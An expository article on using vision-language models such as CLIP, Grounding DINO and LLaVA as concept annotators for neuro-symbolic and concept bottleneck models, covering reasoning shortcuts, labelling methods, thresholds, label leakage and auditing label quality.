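# Vision-language models as concept annotators for neuro-symbolic training

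## Concepts, rules and reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A neural network turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into named, human-readable properties called concepts, and logical rules derive an answer from them. The rules work as intended only if each concept represents the thing it is named after, and training does not ensure this unless the network also learns from images labeled with the concepts they contain. People can label the images by hand, but this is expensive. In recent years, researchers have increasingly obtained the labels from vision-language models instead, which are trained on images together with text.

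Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate the difficulty with a self-driving car. The input is a single dashcam image. The car must either stop or go, and this final answer is the task label. Two concepts matter for the decision, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rule is that the car stops if and only if at least one of them is present:

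stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "if and only if". The example simplifies BDD-OIA, a real dataset of driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions.

### How a rule-based prediction works

A neuro-symbolic predictor has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes the image and outputs a probability for each concept. The inference layer computes the task label from these probabilities using rules that are written in advance and don't change during training.

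Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. These figures come from the same example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026). If the two are independent, the probability is 0.18 that both are present, 0.72 that there is only a red light, 0.02 that there is only a pedestrian, and 0.08 that there is neither. The rule allows "stop" in the first three cases and "go" in the last, so the probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92.

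In general, write x for the image, y for a task label, K for the rules and c for a concept vector, meaning one complete assignment of true or false to all the concepts. Then

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) · Σ_c 1[c and y together satisfy K] · p(c | x)

The bracket equals 1 if the rules allow that concept vector with that task label and 0 otherwise. The probability of a task label is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all concept vectors that the rules allow with it, divided by Z so that the probabilities of the task labels add up to one. Z equals 1 whenever each concept vector fits exactly one task label, as in the driving example. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks built into it, computes predictions this way. Training adjusts the extractor to maximize the average of log p(y | x; K) over the training images, where y is the correct task label for each image.

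This procedure does not use the true concepts. The training data are pairs of an image and a task label, and the formula sums over all permitted concept vectors, regardless of which is correct. If the extractor moves probability from "only a pedestrian" to "only a red light", the sum for "stop" does not change, and neither does the training objective.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Compare an extractor that recognises both concepts with one that systematically takes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians.

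| In the image | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Task label from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| both | both | both | stop |

The two extractors give the same task label in every row, so task accuracy cannot distinguish them, and nothing in training favors one over the other. Other extractors would fit equally well, such as one that outputs "red light" whenever it detects a red light or a pedestrian and never outputs "pedestrian". More data of the same kind would not help, since the table already covers every combination. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, prove that when training data are free of noise and cover all combinations, task labels alone determine the concepts only if each label follows from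 exactly one concept vector. The example does not meet this condition, because "stop" follows from three.

A solution of this sort is a reasoning shortcut. It satisfies the rules and predicts the task labels correctly but assigns wrong meanings to concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts, produced by the extractor, that reaches the highest likelihood the network can reach on the training set but differs from the true distribution of concepts given the image. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes. An extractor that misses pedestrians because it has seen too few of them will also get some task labels wrong, and further training or more examples can correct it. A reasoning shortcut already maximizes the training likelihood, which is all that training optimizes.

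The definition says only that networks can miss the intended concepts, but experiments show that this happens in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to compute whether the sum of three bits is odd or even, with every combination of bits in the training set. For each kind they collected 30 models with near-perfect likelihood, and all of them had learned a shortcut. None did when the network had to process each bit separately. This constraint is natural when the input already comes in separate pieces. It's less clear how to impose it on a street scene, and the 2026 survey lists no test of it on the driving data.

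The same group also trained DeepProbLog on the driving data itself, using task labels only. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections, was 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. This does not strictly meet the definition of a shortcut, because the task score is well short of perfect, but the gap shows that a respectable task score is weak evidence that a model has learned the right concepts.

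### When the rule changes

Marconato and colleagues state in their survey that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is to make accurate predictions that comply with the rules, such as when a car should stop, on data like those used in training. Shortcuts cause problems when somebody uses the concepts for anything else.

The emergency exception is the standard illustration. Suppose the swapped extractor is installed in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that in an emergency the vehicle may pass a red light provided no pedestrian is on the road. A pedestrian steps out where there is no traffic light in sight. The extractor outputs "red light" and no "pedestrian", so the predictor answers "go". The rule is correct and the inference layer has applied it correctly. The fault is in the extractor and was already there during the first task, which could not have exposed it.

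Explanations suffer in the same way, even when the rules stay the same. If the car stopped in front of a pedestrian, the original system would give a nonexistent red light as the reason. Formal verification, which tries to prove properties such as "the car always stops for pedestrians", also depends on the concepts. If the extractor's "pedestrian" means something else, the proof may succeed without establishing anything about actual pedestrians. Explanation and verification are the very reasons people choose neuro-symbolic models over plain neural networks.

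### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, also place a layer of named concepts between image and answer, but they learn the step from concepts to task label from data instead of using written rules. In most later versions, this learned inference layer is sparse and linear. Each task label receives a weighted sum of the concept scores, and most of the weights are zero, so a reader can see which concepts counted and how much. One of the original applications grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that concept and see how the grade changes.

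Learned weights leave more room for error than fixed rules. If the concept named "pedestrian" came to mean "no pedestrian", the driving rule would produce wrong answers and training would correct the concept. A linear layer can instead give the inverted concept a negative weight and still produce the right answers. The survey calls this combination of wrong concepts and wrong inference a joint reasoning shortcut, and reports that joint reasoning shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Koh and colleagues guard against wrong concepts by training on concept labels from the start. Every training image has a task label and, for each concept, a label for whether or to what degree it holds.

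### The price of concept labels

The same remedy is the most direct one available for neuro-symbolic predictors. Training adds a penalty, −log p(correct concept value | image), for each concept label. A single labelled image of a pedestrian without a red light is enough to penalise the swapped extractor. If the labels cover every concept in every possible combination, only the correct assignment remains optimal. With partial coverage this guarantee no longer holds, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Full coverage is hard to achieve because 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, though the rules of the road exclude many of them.

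Even incomplete coverage helps a good deal in practice. When Marconato and colleagues added concept labels to the training of DeepProbLog on the driving scenes, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, while the task score fell slightly, from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels can still be worthwhile if the goal is to get the concepts right.

Some methods address shortcuts without labelling concepts, for example by adding rules or by training on a second task that uses the same concepts. These methods still need a source for the missing information. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses background knowledge about how concepts relate, and finds gains only where that knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the task labels leave.

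People mostly avoid labelling concepts by hand because it takes so much work. The bird dataset in the study by Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million judgements, and these were noisy enough that the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For the x-ray data, radiologists had to assess ten concepts over 36,369 data points. Adding a new concept means going through the images again. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists the cost of labelling every image as a drawback of the design.

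Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, compared the cost of labelling the CelebA dataset with human annotators and with a vision-language model. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They used public quotes from three annotation services and the cost of running the model on a rented processor. Per thousand images, or 40,000 labels, the services quoted between $530 and $2,420, while the model cost about $4. For the whole collection, the services would cost a six-figure sum and the model less than a thousand dollars. The human prices are for simple questions about faces, which don't require an expert such as a radiologist.

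### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model trained on images and text that can score, locate or answer questions about what an image shows. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP, the best-known scoring model, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, so "a pedestrian" should score higher on a street scene with a pedestrian in it than on one without. *Grounding DINO* (2023) introduced a model of the same name that draws boxes around whatever matches a category name or short description. Other VLMs, such as LLaVA, answer questions about an image in words. Newer models increasingly combine these abilities. Qwen3-VL, one of the two open-weight models tested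 in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), answers questions and can also give an object's coordinates. Newer models are also much better at locating objects. On RefCOCO, a benchmark for locating objects from descriptions, *GroundingPI* (2026) reports an F1 score of 51 for Grounding DINO and nearly 93 for the best of several recent VLMs. Much of the research on concept labels still uses CLIP and Grounding DINO, so its error rates are not those of the best VLMs now available.

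A VLM that supplies concept labels or scores for training is called the annotator, and a concept bottleneck model trained on them is called VLM-guided. VLM annotators are attractive because they need only the names or descriptions of the concepts, and adding another concept takes almost no extra effort. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which VLM labels make concept-based models possible where no expert labels exist, but the concepts the models learn tend to be less accurate.

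It is hard to say in general how much less accurate VLM labels are than human ones. In Lu and Zhong's comparison, the VLM agreed with the original human labels in 79.5 percent of cases, with agreement of 97 percent on eyeglasses and 23 percent on pale skin. Not all of the disagreements were VLM errors. Two reviewers rechecked the disputed labels and sided more often with the VLM on twenty attributes and with the original labels on the other twenty.

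The pattern of labelling errors matters more than their average rate. Random errors spread over many images may partly cancel out in training, but the extractor can learn a systematic error that recurs on a recognisable kind of input. Human labels can also contain systematic errors. In the driving data, many of the scenes that called for a left turn had the relevant concepts wrongly marked as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues trained, with or without concept labels, predicted them as absent too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) warns that training on a VLM's output may pass on its defects in the same way.

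Suppose an annotator recognises pedestrians in daylight but regularly misses them at night. Its labels for daytime images would stop the extractor from confusing pedestrians with red lights, as intended, but its labels for night images would train the extractor to miss pedestrians too. Whether a machine annotator removes the reasoning shortcut or replaces it with an error of its own depends on which effect is stronger, and on whether anyone can tell before the rule changes.

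## Producing concept labels with a vision-language model

The vision-language model labels the training images before the concept extractor is trained. Given a list of concepts, it compares each image with each concept and produces a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. Each cell holds either a score or a yes or no. The extractor then learns to predict these values from the images alone.

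Almost all methods for filling the table come from research on concept bottleneck models for image classification, where the task label is the class of the pictured object, such as a species of bird. Some steps in these methods don't suit a predictor with fixed rules. One well-known method also lets the task label influence the concept labels, which is a problem if the concept labels are supposed to add information that the task label lacks.

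### Where the concept list comes from

Concepts traditionally come from an expert. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used eight concepts from dermatology, such as a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. For everyday objects, they used ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and collected the parts, properties, materials and categories it lists for each class, such as a truck's bumper or a cat's whiskers. This gave 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs of animals and vehicles.

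ConceptNet has few concepts for specialised subjects. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) tried it on the bird dataset in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*. It supplied no concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani", and the resulting model identified about 2 percent of the birds correctly. With a concept list written by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the model identified 74 percent correctly.

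LaBo, the method introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), collects 500 sentences about each class from GPT-3. A second language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and LaBo removes any class names. A selection algorithm then picks a varied set of phrases that distinguish the class from the others.

Language models also produce concepts that no photograph could show. Debole and colleagues examined the filtered concept lists for birds from several published methods and found "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and a note about the painter Grandma Moses.

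In a neuro-symbolic task, the rules determine which concepts are needed, so the list is complete before anyone runs a VLM. For the simplified driving rule, the list is "pedestrian" and "red light". *V2C-CBM* (2025) treats dependence on a predefined list as a shortcoming of earlier concept bottleneck models, but a rule-based predictor needs one. If the extractor gives no value for "red light", the rule is missing an input.

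A fixed list therefore rules out dropping concepts that the annotator labels badly, which is how many of these methods protect label quality. It also prevents swapping an awkward concept for an easier one. Adding hundreds of concepts until accuracy is high enough would be pointless, because the inference layer would not use them.

The wording given to the VLM can differ from the rule's, such as "a red traffic light" for "red light". This is useful because experts don't choose their terms with a VLM in mind. For example, the bird list used by Debole and colleagues includes "very small size", which is hard to judge from a photograph with nothing in it for scale.

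### Label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, and used no human-provided concept labels. Their procedure, which several later methods adopted, starts from an existing image classifier, the backbone, and places a concept layer between the backbone's features and the final decision.

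For each class, the program uses separate prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt contains two worked examples, and the program runs it twice and pools the answers. The prompt about surroundings adds concepts that aren't properties of the object, such as "a gas station" and "a bowl" in the CIFAR-10 list.

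Five filters then shorten the list. GPT-3 supplied 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, and the filters reduced them as follows.

| The filter removes a concept if | Concepts left | Examples of what it removed |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 164 | "a cat", "truck driver" |
| its similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | 154 | "4 wheels", as a duplicate of "four wheels" |
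| its five highest CLIP scores in the training images average below 0.25 | 147 | "legs", "passengers" |
| the trained concept layer matches its CLIP scores with a similarity below 0.45 | 142 | "a wheel", "a house" |

The second and third filters use two text encoders to compare phrases with other phrases. Only the fourth filter's cut-off varies with the dataset. It is 0.26 for the bird dataset and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. The fifth filter can be applied only after the concept layer has been trained.

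The filters are meant to make explanations readable. Without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were for the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class name. The filters barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 86.3 percent with all of them and 86.6 percent with none.

The last two filters cause problems for a rule-based task because they test how well CLIP and the concept layer handle a concept, not whether it occurs in the pictures. CIFAR-10 has many pictures of horses, deer and dogs, yet "legs" failed the fourth filter. "A wheel" failed the fifth, although two of the dataset's ten classes are cars and trucks. A concept bottleneck model can work without either concept, since "four wheels" and many others remain, but a rule that defines vehicles by their wheels needs the wheel concept. Debole and colleagues set filtering cut-offs to zero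 to stop concepts from disappearing, so that every method would use the same fixed list.

### Training on similarity scores

The scores themselves come from CLIP. Write E_I(x) for the list of numbers, or embedding, that its image encoder produces for an image x, and E_T(t) for the one that its text encoder produces for a phrase t. Their cosine similarity is

s(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖)

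The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their vector lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In practice, matching pairs score far below 1. The fourth filter requires a similarity of only 0.25 to 0.28, even for the five images that fit a concept best.

Label-free CBM computes this score for every training image and every concept. The concept layer is a single matrix of weights, which turns the backbone's features into one output per concept, and training adjusts it until the outputs rise and fall with CLIP's scores. Take one concept, and let p be the list of its CLIP scores over all training images and q the list of the concept layer's outputs for the same images. The program rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written p̄ and q̄, raises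 every entry to the third power and takes the cosine:

sim(p, q) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

Training maximises the sum of this quantity over all concepts. Because the scores are cubed, an image one standard deviation above the mean enters with a value of 1, while an image three standard deviations above it enters with 27. The concept layer therefore learns mainly from images that CLIP scores unusually high or low for the concept.

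The rescaling matters for anyone who wants to attach rules, because the trained layer learns which images look more like pedestrian scenes than others but not the threshold at which a pedestrian counts as present. If CLIP scored every image 0.1 higher for "pedestrian", p̄ and the trained layer would stay the same. Oikarinen and colleagues don't need a threshold for their predictions, since their inference layer multiplies the scores by learned weights. They do use one when they display an explanation, showing a concept with a below-average output as "NOT" that concept. This threshold is far too low for a rare concept. If one street scene in twenty contains a pedestrian, usually many more than one in twenty will score above the mean.

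The inference layer is linear and sparse. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the weights W,

λ · [(1 − α) · ½‖W‖² + α · ‖W‖₁], with α = 0.99

where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class kept between 25 and 35 concepts. In the ImageNet model, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights were not zero.

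The finished model classified 72.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the original classifier. Its accuracy was 74.3 percent on the birds, compared with 76.7 percent for the original, and 43.7 percent on Places365, compared with 48.6 percent. These were strong results for a concept bottleneck model in 2023, but they measure accuracy only on the task labels. Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, and most of that time was spent computing and saving the activations of CLIP and the backbone. CLIP is not needed after training. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the method for subjects that CLIP handles well, and advise using human concept labels where they exist in specialised fields such as medicine.

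### Using the scores without a trained extractor

LaBo skips the concept layer and passes CLIP's similarity scores directly to the inference layer. CLIP is therefore both the annotator and the concept extractor, so it has to run on every new image, and any mistake it makes about a concept reaches the inference layer.

Post-hoc CBM, the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, represents each concept by a vector c in the backbone's feature space and projects the image's features f(x) onto it:

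score(x) = f(x) · c / ‖c‖²

The vector can be CLIP's embedding of the concept's name. The backbone must then be CLIP's own image encoder, because the product is meaningful only if both vectors are in the same space, and the method becomes almost identical to LaBo's scoring. Alternatively, the vector can come from example images. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, fitted a linear boundary between the two groups and used the direction perpendicular to it as the vector. This works with any backbone, and the example images can come from a different dataset. They recommend examples over text for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, which CLIP represents less reliably. Collecting a hundred example images per concept may be acceptable for a short list taken from rules.

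More recent methods score concepts jointly rather than separately. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes the image embedding as a weighted sum of concept embeddings plus a remainder. The weights, only a few of which may be nonzero, serve as concept scores. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, do something similar without any training. They search a bank of about five million phrases from image captions, keep the 2,048 closest to the image, and use sparse regression to find the few that best reconstruct the image's embedding.

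A weight of exactly zero seems to provide a natural "no", which a similarity score never does, but concepts compete for weight. If a list contains both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", either concept alone may reconstruct an image of both well enough, leaving the other with zero weight. The approach also suits long lists better than short ones, since two concepts can't reconstruct much of a street scene. It can still use a prescribed list. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their method with the 312 attributes of the bird dataset in place of the phrase bank.

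*Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects more broadly that methods of this kind assign one number to each concept and ignore how the concepts relate. The ambulance rule depends on whether a pedestrian is on the road. Separate scores for "pedestrian" and "road" can't establish that, so someone would have to write the relation into the phrase, and the VLM might not respond to it.

### From scores to yes-or-no labels

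Rules use concepts that are true or false, and the usual penalty for concept labels requires one of those values to be marked as correct. Similarity scores therefore need a threshold to convert them into labels. In the following example, a program labels three images for the concept "pedestrian", using invented scores of a realistic size.

| Image | Score | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.23 | Threshold 0.26 |
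|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing in daylight | 0.28 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian crossing at night | 0.22 | yes | no | no |
| Empty street with mannequins in a shop window | 0.24 | yes | yes | no |

A threshold of 0.20 labels the mannequins as a pedestrian, while 0.26 excludes them but misses the night-time pedestrian. The middle threshold gets both wrong. No threshold labels all three images correctly, because the mannequins score higher than the person in the dark. The threshold does affect which kind of image is mislabeled. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.26 still leaves one mistake, but moves it from shopping streets to night scenes, where it is much more dangerous.

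A threshold that works for one dataset may fail on another. Oikarinen and colleagues had to lower their fourth threshold for CIFAR-10 because CLIP gives low scores to low-resolution images. A dashcam that records at lower quality after dark could cause the same problem within a single dataset.

Debole and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each concept instead of choosing thresholds by hand. This simple statistical model converts CLIP's embedding of an image into a probability, which they used to assign the label. Fitting it requires some images with known labels, so the procedure now requires human work.

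When concepts are mutually exclusive, their scores can be compared directly. Debole and colleagues did this for Shapes3d, one of the datasets in their study, which consists of computer-generated scenes in which an object has exactly one colour, one size and one shape. They marked the highest-scoring concept in each of these groups as present and the rest as absent. The same method would work for the colour of a traffic light, but only in images that contain one, because it would mark a colour as present even on a street without traffic lights.

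### Detection boxes

An object detector provides more direct evidence for a concept because it has to locate what it detects in the image. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO as the annotator. For each box, the detector outputs coordinates, the matching phrase and a confidence value. The program discards boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less, then labels a concept 1 if any of its boxes remain and 0 otherwise.

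The concept layer then learns from these labels with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Most labels are 0 because any one concept appears in few of the images, so Srivastava and colleagues rescale the loss to compensate. Like Label-free CBM, the trained model runs without its annotator.

Training also sometimes replaces an image with the contents of one box, labelled only with that box's concept. This should discourage the layer from recognising a concept by its background. It also creates some false labels. For example, a close-up of a blue head will normally include the beak, but the label for the beak is 0. In the experiments on birds, cropping a fifth of the time gave the best task accuracy by a tiny margin, and cropping every time was clearly harmful.

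Srivastava and colleagues also use the detector to filter the concept list, removing any concept that never receives a box in the whole training set. They expected this to remove everything non-visual, but Debole and colleagues found "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the bird concepts that remained. A single box just above the threshold keeps a concept on the list, and over thousands of images a detector will draw some boxes by mistake.

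The threshold matters as much here as it does for similarity scores, but task accuracy is little help in choosing it. Srivastava and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the accuracy of the finished models differed by less than one percentage point on both the bird dataset and Places365. Over the same range, the share of bird concepts that the detector missed rose from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Unlike a learned inference layer, which can adjust its weights, fixed rules can't adapt to such a change.

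Detection only works for concepts that have a location in the image, such as a pedestrian or a red light. "The lane is clear" refers to an absence, so there is nothing to draw a box around.

### When the class decides what the detector looks for

VLG-CBM does not search every image for every concept. GPT-3 first writes a separate list of candidate concepts for each class, and the program prompts Grounding DINO only with the list for the class that the image belongs to. In a photograph of a crow, the detector looks for the features listed under "crow" and for nothing else. All other concepts get the label 0, whatever the photograph shows. In symbols, with T for the confidence threshold,

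label of concept j in image i = 1[j is on the list for i's class] · 1[detector finds j in i with confidence above T]

The first factor depends on the task label alone. The concept labels consequently contain information that did not come from looking at the image.

Suppose someone applied this to driving, with "pedestrian" and "red light" listed under "stop" and "green light" listed under "go". A pedestrian crosses against a green light, so the car has to stop. The detector finds the pedestrian but never looks for a green light, so the label for "green light" is 0 even though the light is plainly visible. Over many such images, the extractor learns that "green light" means a green light in a scene where the car may go. A later rule that used the concept for another purpose would get the wrong value.

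The leakage increases as the detector becomes less selective. If it found everything it looked for, the second factor would always be 1 and the labels would copy the class lists. Every "stop" image would be labelled with a pedestrian and a red light, and every "go" image with neither. An extractor trained on these labels would always satisfy the driving rule but be wrong about most "stop" images. It would have learned this reasoning shortcut from the concept labels. Grounding DINO rejects some candidates, so the real labels lie between this extreme and a proper inspection of the image. A low threshold moves them closer to copies of the class lists.

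The extractor is not given the class of a new image, but it may be able to infer it. In the bird experiments, the concept layer sits on top of a network that had already learned to distinguish the 200 species. That network's features make it easy to infer the species, which is a good predictor of the labels that depend on it.

Human concept labels can also depend only on the class, as they do when Koh and colleagues take a majority vote for each bird species. This does limited harm for birds, because most members of a species look alike. In driving scenes, however, whether a car stopped for a pedestrian or a red light varies from one "stop" image to the next, and the concept labels are meant to distinguish these cases.

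The remedy is to search every image for the whole list of concepts. This takes more computation and gives the detector more chances to produce false positives, but it keeps the task label out of the annotation process. It is also the natural choice when the list comes from rules, since such a list isn't divided by class.

### Yes-or-no questions

A generative VLM can label concepts by answering questions about an image in words. Debole and colleagues used a small version of LLaVA this way, as a baseline for more elaborate methods. For every training image and every concept, they asked the model whether the image contained the concept and requested a "Yes" or "No" answer. If the model replied with something else, they added the beginning of a sentence that only "Yes" or "No" could complete. If that also failed, they set the label to 0.

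This last step records an unusable answer as a zero, meaning the concept is absent. If the model tends to give rambling answers about dark or cluttered pictures, their labels will contain too many zeros, and the error will be systematic. Leaving the label blank would be safer, since training can skip a missing label.

The template also has a milder form of VLG-CBM's problem, because its opening sentence states the image's class. A model told that the picture shows a cardinal can answer a question about red feathers without using the picture. In the celebrity-face experiments, the class is the person's gender, so the template as written would state the gender before asking about a moustache. Deleting the opening sentence stops the template from revealing the class.

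Questions are more flexible than the other kinds of prompt because they can describe a relation, such as a pedestrian standing in the car's lane, or an absence, such as a clear road. They need no separate threshold, although the model still applies one internally, answering "Yes" only when "Yes" is more probable than "No".

The drawback is the number of queries. For the celebrity faces, Debole and colleagues had 25,000 training images and 39 concepts, which makes 975,000 questions. CLIP would process each image and each phrase only once, about 25,000 operations, and could then calculate the scores with simple multiplication. The cost of queries was prohibitive in some earlier work on text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one method asked GPT-4 several questions about each document and could cover only 250 documents from its datasets. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck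 Models with LLM Priors* describes the same trade-off between considering more candidate concepts and paying for more answers. The $4 per thousand photographs in Lu and Zhong's comparison suggests that price is now less of an obstacle for images, and a concept list taken from rules is usually short.

LangCBM, a 2026 method presented in *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, has the VLM describe the visual concepts in an image. A lightweight second stage extracts the concept values from the text and predicts the class. Fine-tuning, optionally followed by reinforcement learning, makes the descriptions more accurate. A person can read and correct the text, which replaces the concept layer. The system always needs the VLM to describe new images, so LangCBM is better understood as a concept extractor than as a way to produce labels for training one.

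### Concepts that get their names afterwards

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order, learning features first and naming them afterward. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. This network learns a large set of features and reconstructs each embedding from a small number of them. The method then gives each feature the word whose CLIP text embedding fits it best, and trains a linear layer to classify images from the named features. Because the features don't depend on a task, one set can serve many datasets.

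Debole and colleagues had to leave this method out of their comparison because it can't take a prescribed list of concepts. The autoencoder finds whichever features are useful for reconstruction. Several might be given names related to traffic lights, or one might respond to traffic lights of any colour, and nothing ensures that exactly one corresponds to "red light". The method is therefore unusable for a task with given rules, however good the features are.

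### Doing without CLIP

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis object to a different feature of the standard approach, the use of CLIP to supply the scores. The new model inherits CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be swayed by words that appear in the image. Their 2026 method connects an existing image classifier to a text encoder that has never processed an image, and uses no VLM as annotator.

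A small network maps the classifier's image features to a vector v in the text encoder's space. The text encoder also embeds a phrase such as "an image of a goldfish" for each of the K classes, which gives vectors u₁ to u_K. Training adjusts the small network so that the similarities v · u₁ to v · u_K reproduce the probabilities that the classifier itself assigns to the classes. If o_k is the probability of class k, the loss is

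L = −Σ_k o_k · log( exp(v · u_k) / Σ_j exp(v · u_j) )

The formula uses no labels. Afterwards, a concept's score is the similarity between v and the embedding of the concept's name, and the user can change the list of concepts at will. The weights of the inference layer also require no training, since they come from comparing concept names with class names. Sammani and colleagues applied the method to 40 classifiers. Their best model reaches 86.4 percent on ImageNet, but it uses a much stronger backbone than those available to Oikarinen and colleagues.

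It is less clear whether a high concept score means that the concept is visible in the image. The word "fins" doesn't occur in the class names used for training. The network learns to place a goldfish picture near "goldfish", and "fins" is close by because the two words are related. A goldfish photographed with its fins out of sight could well get a high score for "fins" too. The method also inherits the classifier's biases instead of CLIP's. For a picture of a dumbbell, the highest-scoring concept was a lifting arm, because most training photographs of dumbbells include an arm.

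The method has a more basic problem on rule-based tasks with few possible answers, because the loss depends on the image only through the K similarities to the class names. With a thousand classes, these similarities fix the position of v fairly well. If the only classes are "stop" and "go", a network can match the classifier perfectly while the similarity between v and "pedestrian" takes almost any value. The method would need a classifier with many more classes than the task has, and the concept information would then come from the extra classes.

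### The methods compared

The table covers the methods as applied to a new task. "Run time" means use on new images after training.

| Method | What it produces | Main cost | Works with a prescribed list | VLM needed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | similarity scores | one CLIP pass per image | yes, with the filters off | no |
| LaBo | similarity scores | one CLIP pass per image | yes | yes |
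| Post-hoc CBM | projection scores | one backbone pass per image, plus example images if text is not enough | yes | only if the backbone is CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | yes-or-no labels and boxes | one or more detector runs per image | yes, for concepts with a location | no |
| Questions to a generative VLM | yes-or-no labels | one query per image and concept | yes | no |
| LangCBM | written descriptions | fine-tuning, then text generation for every image | yes | yes |
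| Discover-then-Name | feature strengths, named afterwards | training an autoencoder once | no | yes |
| CLIP-free CBM | similarity scores | training a small network | yes, but unreliable with few classes | no |

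## Checking the labels before training

VLM labels cost little to produce, but their quality varies by concept, and nobody can judge it without looking at the images. The usual check is an audit, in which people label a small sample of the training images by hand and a program compares their labels with the VLM's for each concept.

### Auditing a sample

The sample should be a random subset of the images that the extractor will train on. The people labelling it shouldn't see the annotator's answers or the task label, since someone who knows that the car stopped will look harder for a red light. If two people label each image independently, their disagreements show which concepts have unclear definitions. Auditing 1,000 street scenes for 21 concepts takes 21,000 judgements per person, which would cost between about $280 and $1,270 at the prices that Lu and Zhong collected from annotation services.

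The comparison needs two numbers for each concept. Precision is the share of the annotator's "yes" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of images containing the concept that the annotator labels "yes". Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading when a concept is rare. If 50 of the 1,000 scenes contain a pedestrian, an annotator that answers "no" every time is 95 percent accurate but has zero recall, while one that detects most of the pedestrians has a recall above 50 percent.

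| | Always "no" | Detects most pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a pedestrian labelled "yes" | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Scenes without one labelled "yes" | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |

The useless annotator has the higher accuracy. Accuracy also does not show that more than half of the other annotator's "yes" labels are wrong. Precision and recall have to be read together, because an annotator that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05.

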